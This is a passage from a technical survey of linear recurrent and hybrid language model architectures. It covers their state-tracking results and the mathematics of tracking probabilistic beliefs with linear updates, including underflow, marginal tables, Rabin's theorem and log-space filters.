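Olmo Hybrid is the best test so far of whether recurrent layers that can track permutations make a better general language model. Merrill and colleagues kept its data and training close to those of Olmo 3, but replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match Olmo 3's loss on web text and 49% fewer to match its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After a second stage of training on selected data, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in every main category of tests.

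The gains do not clearly come from state tracking. Code should benefit most from it, but the hybrid's coding score was lower than the transformer's after the first stage (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after the second (32.9 against 32.1). On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored only 76.9 when the researchers adapted it to long texts with the same method as Olmo 3, so more than half of the difference came from the change in method. The attention layers that the hybrid replaced covered only a limited window of recent tokens, so part of the remaining gain may come from carrying information further.

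A more direct test is to change only the range of β. Merrill and colleagues did this at seven model sizes. The table gives the results for the two largest, in bits per byte on a set of maths, code and question-answering tasks, where lower is better:

| Model | β up to 1 | β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, 760 million parameters | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1 billion | 0.674 | 0.677 |
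| Hybrid, 760 million | 0.714 | 0.717 |
| Hybrid, 1 billion | 0.667 | 0.669 |

Transformers scored 0.747 and 0.682 at these sizes, so the improvement over them is slightly larger without negative eigenvalues. At four of the five smaller sizes, the hybrid with β up to 2 was ahead, but mostly by less than 0.01.

Merrill and colleagues propose an explanation that treats language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks and assumes that a network needs fewer examples to learn a task it can represent exactly. A more expressive network should then learn more from the same text. The hybrid did use data more efficiently than the transformer, but removing the negative eigenvalues had no clear effect on this efficiency, even though it ruined accuracy on swaps. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with their explanation. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage,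 or that it may be more expressive than transformers even without negative eigenvalues.

The language models in *Complex KDA* gave a similar result. Siems and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the extended ranges that allow rotations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.78 with the extended ranges and 15.73 without them, and average accuracy on nine reasoning tests was 54.06% with them and 54.09% without. In smaller models, the extended ranges raised average accuracy by up to one percentage point, depending on the configuration.

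Yet the larger model did use the new ranges. During training, it developed negative gates and β values above 1, and many transitions in the first two layers had complex eigenvalues. Nobody knows yet what the resulting rotations do, but they may help with something other than state tracking. In *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), negative eigenvalues improved retrieval from the context in 340-million-parameter models. A different change to the update, which did not produce negative eigenvalues in training, improved retrieval even more.

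Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the predictions of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 token by token to find the source of the hybrid's advantage. The advantage was about 60% larger on content words, such as nouns and verbs, than on function words, such as "of" and "the". It almost disappeared where the text repeated a long phrase from earlier. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or attribute, while the transformer was better at predicting closing brackets.

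Li and Merrill hypothesize that the recurrent layers track the people and things in a text. Their tests of roles and attributes give each fact once and don't change it before the model has to recall it. Like StateBench's easiest level, these tests require memory but not the ability to compose changes.

Recurrent layers also caused problems in later training. When Merrill and colleagues turned Olmo Hybrid into a chat model, it kept its lead over Olmo 3 on knowledge but fell behind on difficult maths. Its scores also dropped steeply under some software settings. A slower setting prevented the drop, but storing the recurrent state with 32 bits per number gave similar scores without it, which suggests that rounding errors were building up from token to token.

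### What a bounded memory costs

Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers, or roughly one megabyte, regardless of the text's length. Merrill and colleagues calculate that a full attention layer would need 485 times as much memory for a text of 32,000 tokens. The saving makes the model cheaper to run, but a Gated DeltaNet layer cannot keep every detail of a long text.

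The cost is clearest in tasks that require finding a specific fact in a document. Siems and colleagues tested their 1.3-billion-parameter models on three of them: SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, and SWDE and FDA, which require extracting details from web pages and regulatory documents. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | SQuAD | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 38.2 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
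| Complex KDA | 39.7 | 48.4 | 31.5 |
| KDA, every fourth layer attention | 42.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Complex KDA, every fourth layer attention | 37.8 | 63.9 | 58.9 |

The attention layers roughly doubled accuracy on FDA and raised it by about 15 points on SWDE. The ability to make rotations had little effect on the purely recurrent model's accuracy, and the hybrid model with this ability did somewhat worse than the hybrid without it.

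Loss averaged over all tokens can hide this weakness. Li and Merrill compared three models with 1 billion parameters and found that a purely recurrent one had about the same overall loss as a transformer late in training. The recurrent model was better at predicting new content words. But where the text repeated a sequence of five tokens, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher than the transformer's, so it gave the correct token about 10 to 18% less probability.

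## Tracking a probability distribution with a linear update

In the Python sessions on which Siems and colleagues trained DeltaNet, every command spells out which variables change places. Real programs are often less open:

```
a, b = 1, 2
if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a
print(a)
```

After the second line, a reader can only give each order of the two values a probability of one half. If the third line prints 1, the swap did not happen, and the reader knows both values again.

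Siems and colleagues describe three sources of such uncertainty in code. A program may branch on a value missing from the model's input, such as a random number, a hidden setting or the reply of an outside service. A model may skip a long loop because following it would take too much computation, which leaves the result uncertain. And some tasks require finding a function's input from its output. If a function squares its input and returns 4, the input may have been 2 or −2. In the last two cases, the model has to account for several possible states even if nothing in the program is random.

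What the network has to track here is a belief: the probability of each possible state, given the inputs so far.

### An automaton with random moves and reveals

To study this problem, Siems and colleagues define a probabilistic finite-state automaton with state reveals. It keeps a DFA's finite set of states, start state and alphabet, but two functions describe what a symbol σ does:

- The transition function δ gives, for each state and symbol, a probability distribution over the next state.
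- The reveal function ρ assigns to each symbol a set of states.

At each step the environment, which has access to the true state, picks a symbol σ whose set ρ(σ) contains that state. The system then moves at random according to δ. An observer who sees only the symbols can rule out every state outside ρ(σ).

The program above has two states, one for each order of the values. Its second line is a symbol that moves the state at random and gives no information about it, since the symbol's set contains both states. The printed 1 is a symbol that leaves the state unchanged and rules out one order.

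Several older models are similar. In a hidden Markov model, the state also changes at random, but each state only makes certain signals more or less likely. A partially observable decision process adds an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot in an office building whose movements and sensors are both unreliable.

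| Model | Next state | What an input or signal tells the observer | Who chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | fixed by the symbol | the exact next state | anyone |
| Hidden Markov model | random | which states are more likely | there are none |
| Partially observable decision process | random, depends on the action | which states are more likely | an agent seeking reward |
| Automaton with state reveals | random, depends on the symbol | which states are impossible | the environment |

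If every transition has one definite outcome and no symbol rules anything out, the automaton with reveals is a DFA.

### From one belief to the next

Updating the belief b for a symbol σ takes three steps:

```
delete:        u(q)   =  b(q) if q is in ρ(σ), otherwise 0
renormalise:   b′(q)  =  u(q) / s,    where s is the sum of all u(q)
move:          new belief in q′  =  Σ b′(q) · (probability that σ moves q to q′)
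```

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows the arithmetic. A robot is in a corridor of four cells, and the third cell contains a goal that it would recognise. The robot is equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise it moves west. Walls stop it at both ends. After the move, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The robot does not see the goal, so the third probability becomes 0. The others add up to 0.667, and dividing them by this sum gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.55, and dividing by that sum gives a belief of 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736.

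The rule for reveals assumes that the choice of symbol carries no information beyond the set ρ(σ). Suppose the ball in the shell game is equally likely to be under any of the three cups, and the dealer, who knows where it is, always lifts an empty cup but never the left one. If the dealer lifts the middle cup, the rule gives the left and right cups a probability of 1/2 each. The correct probabilities are 1/3 for the left cup and 2/3 for the right, because the dealer had to lift the middle cup if the ball was on the right but could have lifted either the middle or the right cup if it was on the left. A plain print statement avoids this problem because the program prints the same variable whatever value it holds.

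Deleting and moving are both linear. Deleting states multiplies the belief by a diagonal matrix Z(σ) with a 1 for each state in ρ(σ) and a 0 for every other state. Moving multiplies it by a matrix M(σ) of transition probabilities, whose columns each add up to one. Only the division by s is nonlinear, because s depends on the old belief.

A small example with three states proves that no linear update of the belief itself can include this division, even with an additive input term. Let a reveal rule out state 1:

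| Old belief | New belief |
|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0.45, 0.05, 0.5) | (0, 0.09, 0.91) |

The third old belief is the average of the first two. A linear update, with or without an additive term, maps the average of two vectors to the average of their updated values, so it would update the third belief to (0, 0.5, 0.5).

### Postponing the division

A linear RNN can leave the division to its decoder, which may be nonlinear. The recurrence then only deletes and moves:

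```
hₜ = M(σₜ) Z(σₜ) hₜ₋₁,    with h₀ equal to the starting belief
```

This loses nothing in exact arithmetic. If hₜ₋₁ is the correct belief times some number c, then hₜ is the next correct belief times c·sₜ, where sₜ is the share of probability that survives the reveal at step t. The decoder can therefore recover the belief by dividing hₜ by the sum of its entries, and that sum is

```
s₁ · s₂ · … · sₜ
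```

For the robot in the corridor it is 0.667 × 0.55, or about 0.37, after two moves.

For printed values, the product is the probability that the program would print the values it has printed so far. Each print with two equally likely values halves the stored vector, so a long program with unpredictable output always drives the vector towards zero. Siems and colleagues note that this problem is a long-standing one in computing with hidden Markov models. The usual remedies, rescaling at every step or storing logarithms, generally make the recurrence nonlinear.

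Only the reveals cause this loss. If each reveal leaves 90% of the remaining probability, about 0.00003 is left after 100 reveals. In their appendix, Siems and colleagues give a similar figure for a noisy transition that keeps the current state with probability 0.9. But a noisy transition only moves probability between states, so the entries still sum to 1 until a reveal removes some of it.

### Three states and a vector that halves

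The main example has three states. State 1 could stand for a crashed server, and states 2 and 3 for two configurations in which it may be running. At each move, a running server crashes with probability 1/2 and otherwise keeps its configuration. A crashed server stays crashed. After each move, a reveal shows that the server is still running but doesn't show which configuration it is in.

| Step | Stored vector h | Belief |
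|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| move | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| reveal: 2 or 3 | (0, 1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| move | (1/4, 1/8, 1/8) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| reveal: 2 or 3 | (0, 1/8, 1/8) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| move | (1/8, 1/16, 1/16) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
| reveal: 2 or 3 | (0, 1/16, 1/16) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |

The belief returns to the same value after every cycle, but the stored vector halves each time. In the common 16-bit format, whose smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, both remaining entries round to zero in the 24th cycle, so the decoder has to divide zero by zero. In a 32-bit format, this happens in the 149th cycle.

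An additive input term doesn't solve the problem. After each reveal, the layer could add 1/4 to the entries for states 2 and 3, which would bring the vector in the table back to (0, 1/2, 1/2). But if the belief had been (0, 0.9, 0.1), the correct belief after a cycle would still be (0, 0.9, 0.1), because the server crashes equally often in both configurations. The layer would compute (0, 0.45, 0.05) and add (0, 0.25, 0.25), which gives (0, 0.7, 0.3). The additive term depends only on the input, so it can't restore the two entries in the right proportion.

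Doubling the vector at every reveal would keep the proportion and exactly offset the loss in this sequence. But if reveals came with no moves in between, they would remove nothing, and the vector would double each time.

### One entry for every order

For shuffled variables, Siems and colleagues consider two ways to store the belief. One is the joint representation, which has an entry for each of the n! possible orders. When every swap is visible, a network needs only n numbers to hold the order of n objects. Those numbers are not enough under uncertainty, because a linear update averages them over the possible orders. For example, if the outer two of three cups are equally likely to have been swapped or left in place, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) average to (2, 2, 2). A thorough shuffle of all three cups also gives (2, 2, 2), even though the middle cup could then have moved too.

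The paper's appendix gives an example with three objects in the order 1 2 3. An unreliable command is meant to swap the first two, but half the time it swaps the first and third instead. Of the six entries, those for 2 1 3 and 3 2 1 are now 1/2, and the rest are 0. The next input shows that object 3 is in the first position. Only 3 2 1 and 3 1 2 are compatible with this, so the layer sets the other four entries to 0. The only nonzero entry left is the one for 3 2 1, which is still 1/2 although the probability of that order is now 1.

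To restore the missing half, the additive term would have to add it to 3 2 1 and nothing to 3 1 2. With a different history, 3 1 2 could have been the order that remained possible, and the same input would have to add the half there instead. In general, a reveal of one object's position is compatible with (n − 1)! orders, and the past determines which of them are still possible. The joint representation therefore shrinks whenever reveals keep removing probability, as in the server example.

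### A table of positions

The marginal representation is an n × n table H. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that position i holds element j. Every row and column adds up to one because each position holds exactly one element and each element is in exactly one position.

A random shuffle replaces rows by weighted averages of rows. For example, a swap of positions 2 and 3 that happens with probability 1/2 turns both rows into their average. When an input reveals that position i holds element j, the layer clears row i and column j and writes a 1 where they cross:

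```
H  →  (I − eᵢeᵢᵀ) H (I − eⱼeⱼᵀ) + eᵢeⱼᵀ
```

Here eᵢ is the one-hot vector for place i. The update multiplies H from both sides, but each new entry is still a weighted sum of old entries plus a constant, and the weights depend only on the input. The model is therefore a linear RNN whose state has n² entries. Siems and colleagues note that the published code for Kimi Delta Attention contains a similar two-sided update.

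The additive term is useful here because the reveal determines which entry must be set to 1, whatever its old value was. The remaining rows and columns may no longer sum to one. The decoder corrects this with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats until all the sums are one.

If the reveals regularly cover all the elements, no entry shrinks for long before a reveal restores it. But Siems and colleagues also found a sequence in which one entry shrinks forever. It starts with elements 1, 2 and 3 in order and repeats two inputs: positions 2 and 3 swap with probability 1/2, and then a reveal shows that position 2 holds element 2. The first two cycles are

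```
1 0 0      1  0   0      1 0  0       1  0   0       1 0  0
0 1 0  →   0 1/2 1/2  →  0 1  0   →   0 1/2 1/4  →   0 1  0
0 0 1      0 1/2 1/2     0 0 1/2      0 1/2 1/4      0 0 1/4
```

Every reveal shows that no swap took place, so the correct table after each cycle is the initial one. The reveal restores the entry for element 2, but element 3 never appears in the input. Its entry starts at 1 and halves each cycle, and in the common 16-bit format it rounds to zero in the 25th cycle.

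With three elements, a better decoder could still get the answer by elimination, because position 3 is the only one left for element 3. Elimination no longer works with a fourth element. Suppose positions 2 and 3 swap with probability 1/2, then positions 2 and 4 do the same, and after each possible swap a reveal shows that position 2 holds element 2. The entries for elements 3 and 4 now both halve in each round. Once they round to zero, the table is the same whether the last two elements are in the order 3 4 or 4 3, so no decoder can distinguish the two orders. With exact arithmetic, the inputs would still determine the order.

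### What the table leaves out

Even with unlimited precision, the table is not in general the exact belief. It stores how likely each element is to be in each position but not how the elements' positions depend on one another. The gap grows quickly with the number of elements:

| Elements | Independent numbers in the joint belief | Independent numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 23 | 9 |
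| 5 | 119 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 81 |

A short program is enough to make the difference visible:

```
a, b, c, d = 1, 2, 3, 4
if random() < 0.5:
    a, b = b, a
    c, d = d, c
print(a)
```

If the program prints 1, neither swap happened, so c must be 3. In the table, the printed value determines a and, after normalisation, b. The rows for c and d don't change, so they still give the values 3 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each. That would be correct if the program had used a separate random number for each swap. The table would be the same in that case, so no decoder can give the right answer for both programs.

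Huang, Guestrin and Guibas (2009), in *Fourier Theoretic Probabilistic Inference over Permutations*, studied the same difficulty in tracking people by camera, where a tracker may confuse two people after they pass close to each other. They showed that random swaps cause no errors in such a table. All errors come from observations, which can create dependencies that the table can't represent. Suppose Alice is at position 1 or 2 with probability 0.9, and so is Bob. If an observation then shows that Cathy is at one of these two positions, Alice and Bob can't both be there. A table that stores each person's position probabilities separately can't record this constraint on the pair.

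A larger table can store probabilities for the positions of pairs or triples of people. Huang and colleagues proved that if the table stores triples, the probabilities for pairs remain exact after one observation of a single person, but those for triples may not. Repeated observations can therefore spread errors to the probabilities for pairs and single people too, unless the table stores all n! orders. They found that the errors were small in practice as long as the probabilities were spread over many orders.

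Postponing the normalisation adds an error of its own. In another of their examples, Alice, Bob and Cathy start at positions 1, 2 and 3. The people at positions 1 and 2 may have swapped, then those at 1 and 3, and finally an observation shows Bob at position 1. Bob can be there only if the first swap happened and the second did not, so Alice is at position 2 and Cathy at position 3. If each swap has a probability of 1/2, Siems and colleagues' update gives

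| | Alice | Bob | Cathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The 1/4 should be 0, because Alice can't be at position 3. Sinkhorn–Knopp gradually shrinks this entry towards 0. It is 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on after successive rounds of row normalisation, so the decoder gets the right answer if it runs for long enough.

But the recurrence continues from the uncorrected table. Suppose positions 2 and 3 then swap with probability 1/4. Alice should be at position 2 with probability 0.75, but the decoder gives about 0.67. With the joint vector, the division can wait because it affects all entries equally. Sinkhorn–Knopp scales each row by a different factor, so if the scaling is postponed, a later swap averages the rows with the wrong weights.

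### No general impossibility theorem

Siems and colleagues proved that the stored values decay in two natural representations. They call this strong evidence that linear RNNs have an inherent difficulty with probabilistic state tracking, and say that stable tracking "appears infeasible" without a nonlinear step in the recurrence or limits on the reveals. They do not prove that every linear RNN must fail. In the abstract of the ICLR version, *Learning State-Tracking from Code*, they make the narrower claim that linear RNNs cannot guarantee stable tracking for some sequences.

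At fixed precision, an impossibility theorem that covered linear RNNs of every size would be false. If a program rounds the belief after each update, only finitely many beliefs can occur, so the rounded update is a DFA. A linear layer can run this DFA with one entry for each state. In the server example, rounding to whole percentages leaves 5,151 possible beliefs, and a layer with that many entries would repeat the cycle of moves and reveals forever without decay.

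Siems and colleagues mention this workaround but reject it as impractical for permutations. They count 10⁸¹ states for ten elements with only ten levels for each independent number in the marginal table. The joint representation for n elements would have 2^(n!) states even with two levels per entry, or about 10³⁶ for five elements. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to limit the size of the network, and nobody has shown how that size must grow if the network can use a more efficient encoding than one entry per belief.

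The decay arguments also apply only to a single recurrence whose matrices depend only on the current symbol. In a network with several layers, a lower layer could, for instance, remember the last three inputs. Suppose element 2 was at position 2, then may have moved, and then turned out to be at position 2 after all. An upper layer that runs one step behind the input could then leave its table unchanged, which would stop the decay in both permutation sequences above. This approach could still fail on sequences where the inputs that reveal an element's position are further apart, and it is not known whether some sequence makes every multilayer network of a given size fail.

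Another option is to change what the state stores. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) agree that a linear memory cannot in general reproduce the exact belief update, but they construct linear updates of logarithms that are exact when transitions are deterministic.

No experiment yet supports the comparison with nonlinear networks. Siems and colleagues say in their abstract that linear RNNs "can be worse" than nonlinear ones at this task, but they report no test of either kind of network on random or hidden transitions. The appendix section on probabilistic tracking contains only the calculation with six orders and a discussion of decay and resets. According to the list of author contributions, Korbinian Pöppel ran preliminary experiments comparing linear and nonlinear RNNs on probabilistic state tracking,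 but the paper does not include the results.

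## When a linear update is enough to track probabilities

When a linear layer postpones the division, how serious the loss of scale is depends on the number format, what the state stores and how random the system is. Arguments below without a cited source are original, and most are short enough to check by hand.

### How many reveals a number format survives

The postponed update multiplies the state by a fixed matrix for each symbol, so it is a weighted automaton. The four-layer constructions of Merrill and colleagues can run it at polynomial precision. If all probabilities are multiples of 1/q, each entry of the state after T steps is a whole number divided by a power of q. Storing that number takes roughly T log₂ q bits, and with that many bits the layer tracks the belief exactly.

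Approximate tracking takes far fewer bits. A floating-point number stores its exponent separately, so 2⁻ᵀ needs an exponent of only about log₂ T bits. Rounding errors also grow slowly, because the update only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers, so nothing cancels. If every operation has a relative error of at most u and each entry takes m operations per step, the relative error after T steps is at most about mTu. The digits therefore also need only about log₂ T bits, plus a constant. This holds for layers that multiply by the transition probabilities directly. DeltaNet's construction also subtracts, so its errors could grow faster.

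Real formats have a fixed exponent. The table shows how many times a number can halve in each:

| Format | From 1, with full accuracy | From 1, before it rounds to zero | From the largest power of two, before it rounds to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 14 | 24 | 39 |
| bfloat16 | 126 | 133 | 260 |
| 32-bit | 126 | 149 | 276 |
| 64-bit | 1,022 | 1,074 | 2,097 |

A reveal that leaves a share s of the probability shrinks the joint vector by log₂(1/s) halvings. If a program keeps shuffling five variables thoroughly and printing one of them, each print adds 2.3 halvings, so the joint vector lasts for about 60 prints in the 32-bit format and about 460 in the 64-bit one before it underflows. If each reveal leaves 90% of the probability, the 32-bit format can handle about 980 reveals. Predictable output adds no halvings. A format with a 32-bit exponent would allow about two billion halvings,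 but current hardware has no fast arithmetic for one.

### Multiplying by a constant for each symbol

In the server example, doubling the vector at every reveal offsets the loss only if a move comes before each reveal. A hidden coin shows that sometimes no set of fixed factors, one for each symbol, keeps the scale of the joint vector stable for every input. The symbol m means that someone tosses the coin again without showing the result, and r reveals that it shows heads. With the constants c and d, the matrices for the joint vector (heads, tails) are

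```
A(m)  =  c ×  1/2  1/2      A(r)  =  d ×  1  0
              1/2  1/2                    0  0
```

Three repeating inputs make incompatible demands on the constants:

| Input | Factor per repetition | Condition for a stable scale |
|---|---|---|
| m m m … | c | c = 1 |
| r r r … | d | d = 1 |
| m r m r … | cd/2 | cd = 2 |

The best compromise is to set both constants to the fourth root of 2. The scale then changes by at most that factor per symbol, compared with the square root of 2 without rescaling. This roughly doubles the length the layer can handle, but the vector still eventually vanishes or overflows.

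Yet the coin is easy to track. After m the belief is always (1/2, 1/2), and after r it is always (1, 0). A layer can set its transition matrix to zero and let the additive input term write the new belief. It can also move the probability of tails to heads instead of deleting it:

```
A(r)  =  1  1
         0  0
```

The columns of this matrix add up to one, so no probability disappears. The scale problem therefore came from the choice of representation.

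The same is true of the server example. Suppose the layer stores the probability c that the server has crashed, and the probability x that it is in the first configuration if it is still running. A move changes c to c/2 + 1/2, a reveal sets c to 0, and x never changes. The decoder then computes the belief

```
(c,  (1 − c)x,  (1 − c)(1 − x))
```

Both stored numbers stay between 0 and 1 for any sequence of moves and reveals, so this linear layer can run forever.

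This method relies on both configurations being equally likely to crash on each move. If the first survived a move with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4, each move would multiply the odds of the first against the second by 2/3. A layer could still track these odds by storing their logarithm and adding log(2/3) at every move. It is unclear which other systems have a representation that avoids the loss of scale.

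### When a finite automaton is enough

If only finitely many beliefs can occur, a linear layer can track them as the states of a DFA without rounding them. Full reveals, which show the exact state, can keep the number of beliefs finite. If one comes at least once every K symbols, the belief depends only on the symbols from the last full reveal onward, and there are finitely many such sequences. Siems and colleagues point out that a linear layer can treat a full reveal as a reset, and that frequent full reveals also stop the decay that partial reveals cause.

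The number of possible beliefs is also finite if only the starting state is uncertain. The belief then depends on which starting states are still possible and where the inputs have moved each of them. For example, if a ball is equally likely to be under any of three cups and all swaps are visible, only seven beliefs can occur, one for each nonempty set of cups. This case includes inferring an unknown input from a program's output, if the program has finitely many states and makes no random choices.

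Michael Rabin proved a more general result in 1963 for automata with random transitions but no reveals. Such an automaton accepts a string if its probability of ending in an accepting state is above a threshold, called the cut-point. The cut-point is isolated if this probability differs from it by at least some δ > 0 for every string. Rabin showed that the accepted language is then regular, and that a DFA with at most

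```
(1 + r/δ)ᴺ⁻¹
```

states can recognise it, where N is the number of states of the random automaton and r the number of accepting ones. With one accepting state and δ = 0.1, the bound is 121 for three states and about 2.4 billion for ten.

The proof uses the fact that random moves never increase the distance between two beliefs. If two strings lead to nearly the same belief, their acceptance probabilities stay close whatever symbols follow, so they cannot end up on opposite sides of the gap around the cut-point. The DFA can therefore treat the two strings alike, and it needs only finitely many states because only finitely many beliefs can all be far from one another.

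This argument fails for reveals. The beliefs (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.02) are close together, but a reveal that rules out the first state turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The theorem itself also fails with reveals, as a variant of the server example shows. Let the symbol a crash the server with probability 1/2 if it is in the first configuration, and let b do the same for the second. After every a or b, a reveal shows that the server is still running. If the odds start at 3 to 2 in favour of the first configuration, then after i a's and j b's they are

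```
3 · 2ʲ⁻ⁱ  to  2
```

The first configuration is more likely exactly when there have been at least as many b's as a's. Its probability is never between 3/7 and 3/5, so a cut-point of 1/2 is isolated. But no DFA can compare two counts that grow without limit, so no fixed-precision network, linear or nonlinear, can identify the more likely configuration at every input length.

In this system, renormalising after each step can even be worse than counting. In the 32-bit format, about 150 a's in a row reduce the probability of the first configuration to the smallest positive number or to zero. Once that probability is zero, no number of b's can restore it. A linear layer that adds 1 for each b and subtracts 1 for each a stays exact in the same format until the difference between the two counts exceeds about 16 million.

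### Systems that forget their past

When transitions are random enough, old inputs hardly affect the belief. Suppose a hidden coin flips over with probability 0.1 at each step, and a noisy sensor then reports which side is up. Two observers start with different beliefs but see the same reports. If we measure their beliefs in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of heads), each report shifts both beliefs by the same amount, and accounting for the possible flip shrinks the difference between them by at least 20% at each step. After one step the beliefs differ by at most log 81, or about 4.4. After 22 more they differ by less than 0.04, so the probabilities of heads differ by less than 0.01.

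A network that stores only the last 23 signals can therefore compute the probability to within 0.01, no matter what came before. A linear layer can store these signals exactly by shifting them one place at each step. The decoder could then look up the probability in a table with 2²³ (about 8.4 million) rows, or apply the belief update 23 times in successive feedforward layers.

Garrett Birkhoff's 1957 theorem extends this to more states. If every state can move to every other in one step, two beliefs approach each other at an exponential rate, even with reveals in between. But visible swaps of variables never make the past irrelevant, so a window does not help with them. At the opposite extreme, Zhao and colleagues note that if the transitions are completely random, the latest signal contains all the available information about the current state, so no memory is needed.

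### Storing logarithms

Multiplying probabilities becomes addition if the layer stores their logarithms, and a linear layer can add. In a hidden Markov model, let e(y) be the vector that gives the probability of the signal y in each state, and let T be the transition matrix. Without normalisation, the logarithms w of the belief follow

```
wₜ = log( T exp(wₜ₋₁) ) + log e(yₜ)
```

with the logarithm and the exponential applied to each entry. The first term is generally nonlinear. But if T is a permutation matrix P, it only rearranges the entries, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

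```
wₜ = P wₜ₋₁ + log e(yₜ)
```

This is a linear RNN with one entry per state, and its decoder recovers the exact belief with a softmax. Suppose two states swap at every step and a sensor reports the current state correctly 90% of the time. If both states are equally likely at first and the sensor reports 1, 2 and 1, the first entry of w minus the second starts at 0 and becomes 2.2, −4.4 and then 6.6. The decoder then gives state 1 a probability of 0.9986.

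Merging is harder because it requires adding probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Zhao and colleagues solve this when the same deterministic transition applies at every step. States that the system cannot return to have zero probability after a few steps, so merging stops. Until then, the additive input term corrects the update using the step number and the latest few signals. When the transition depends on an action, their proof of exactness covers only permutations. In their example, one action sends both of two states to the first, and another sends both to the second. If the actions alternate, neither state's probability stays at zero.

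Zhao and colleagues also consider systems that follow a deterministic rule most of the time but make an irregular jump with a probability proportional to a small number ε. For these they propose the adaptive logit filter:

```
wₜ = (1 − δ) P wₜ₋₁ + δ log e(yₜ)
```

The number δ determines how quickly the filter forgets. If it is too small, the filter keeps following the old state long after a jump. If it is too large, a few misleading signals are enough to cause a mistake. With δ proportional to 1/log(1/ε), the share of steps at which the filter names the wrong state is at most on the order of

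```
ε log(1/ε)
```

which is the same rate as for the exact nonlinear filter. The formula has a simple explanation. The filter takes on the order of 1/δ, or log(1/ε), steps to notice a jump, and jumps occur at a rate proportional to ε.

This guarantee covers only which state is most likely; the probabilities can be far off because of the factors δ and 1 − δ. It also requires every signal to be possible in every state that keeps recurring, which excludes hard reveals such as printed values. A reveal would set the logarithm for a ruled-out state to minus infinity, and multiplying by 1 − δ would leave it there even if a later jump made the state possible again.

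Zhao and colleagues simulated a system with two states and a sensor that was right 90% of the time. They varied ε from 1/30 to 1/250 and measured the error after 1,000 steps over 20,000 runs. The error fell towards zero as jumps became rarer when δ was chosen suitably, but not when δ was 0, 1 or ε², which break the theorem's conditions.

They also trained agents in a game in which a player moves around a ring of 12 positions, trying to stay on two goal positions and avoid three traps. Each move has a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping, and the player sees only which of four beacons appears strongest. Agents that received the linear filter's output learned quickly and scored well. Agents that received the exact filter's logarithms learned slowly and unreliably, because these values kept drifting downwards. Agents that received the softmax of these logarithms got the best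 results.

Both filters were built from knowledge of the game, so these results do not show that a network would learn them. A trainable version of the linear filter with 12 state entries did worse than both, but matched a standard linear RNN with 256 state entries.

### Dividing inside a parallel scan

Renormalisation is a mild kind of nonlinearity, because it can wait until after later linear updates. If f divides a vector by the sum of its entries, then

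```
f( A₂ f(A₁ b) ) = f( A₂ A₁ b )
```

A parallel scan can therefore multiply the matrices in pairs as usual and divide each product by its largest entry. In exact arithmetic, the final belief is the same as if the network had renormalised after every symbol. This update is nonlinear, but the number of parallel rounds still grows only with log T.

The argument does not apply to a layer with an additive input term unless the term is rescaled along with the state. It also fails for the table of positions, where postponing Sinkhorn–Knopp normalization causes errors.

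A single scale factor per matrix can also lose information. In the server variant with a and b, 200 a's in a row multiply the entry for the first configuration by 2⁻²⁰⁰ and leave the second unchanged. Even after division by the largest entry, the first rounds to zero in the 32-bit format. If the server was known to be in the first configuration before the a's, the scan would produce a vector of zeros, whereas renormalising after each step would give the correct belief. Storing a separate exponent for each column of the matrix solves this, because each column corresponds to one possible starting state.

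Belief tracking can already be done in parallel. *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models* (Hassan, Särkkä and García-Fernández, 2021) rewrites the standard algorithm for computing the probabilities of hidden states as two scans, one forwards and one backwards. In a test on a four-state model of a noisy communication channel, with 100,000 signals on a graphics card, the parallel version was about 3,000 to 4,000 times faster than the sequential one.

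The pseudocode divides only at the end, so over 100,000 signals its values would shrink to zero unless the program rescales them along the way or uses logarithms. In the model, the transmitted bit changes with probability 0.05 at each step, so each signal halves the values at least 0.286 times on average. That comes to at least 28,600 halvings, while a 64-bit floating-point number that starts at 1 can be halved only 1,074 times before it becomes zero.

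Matrix size is a more serious obstacle than nonlinearity. A scan over the joint belief for five shuffled variables has to store 120 × 120 matrices, and combining two of them takes about 1.7 million multiplications. With ten variables, each matrix would have more than 10¹³ entries.
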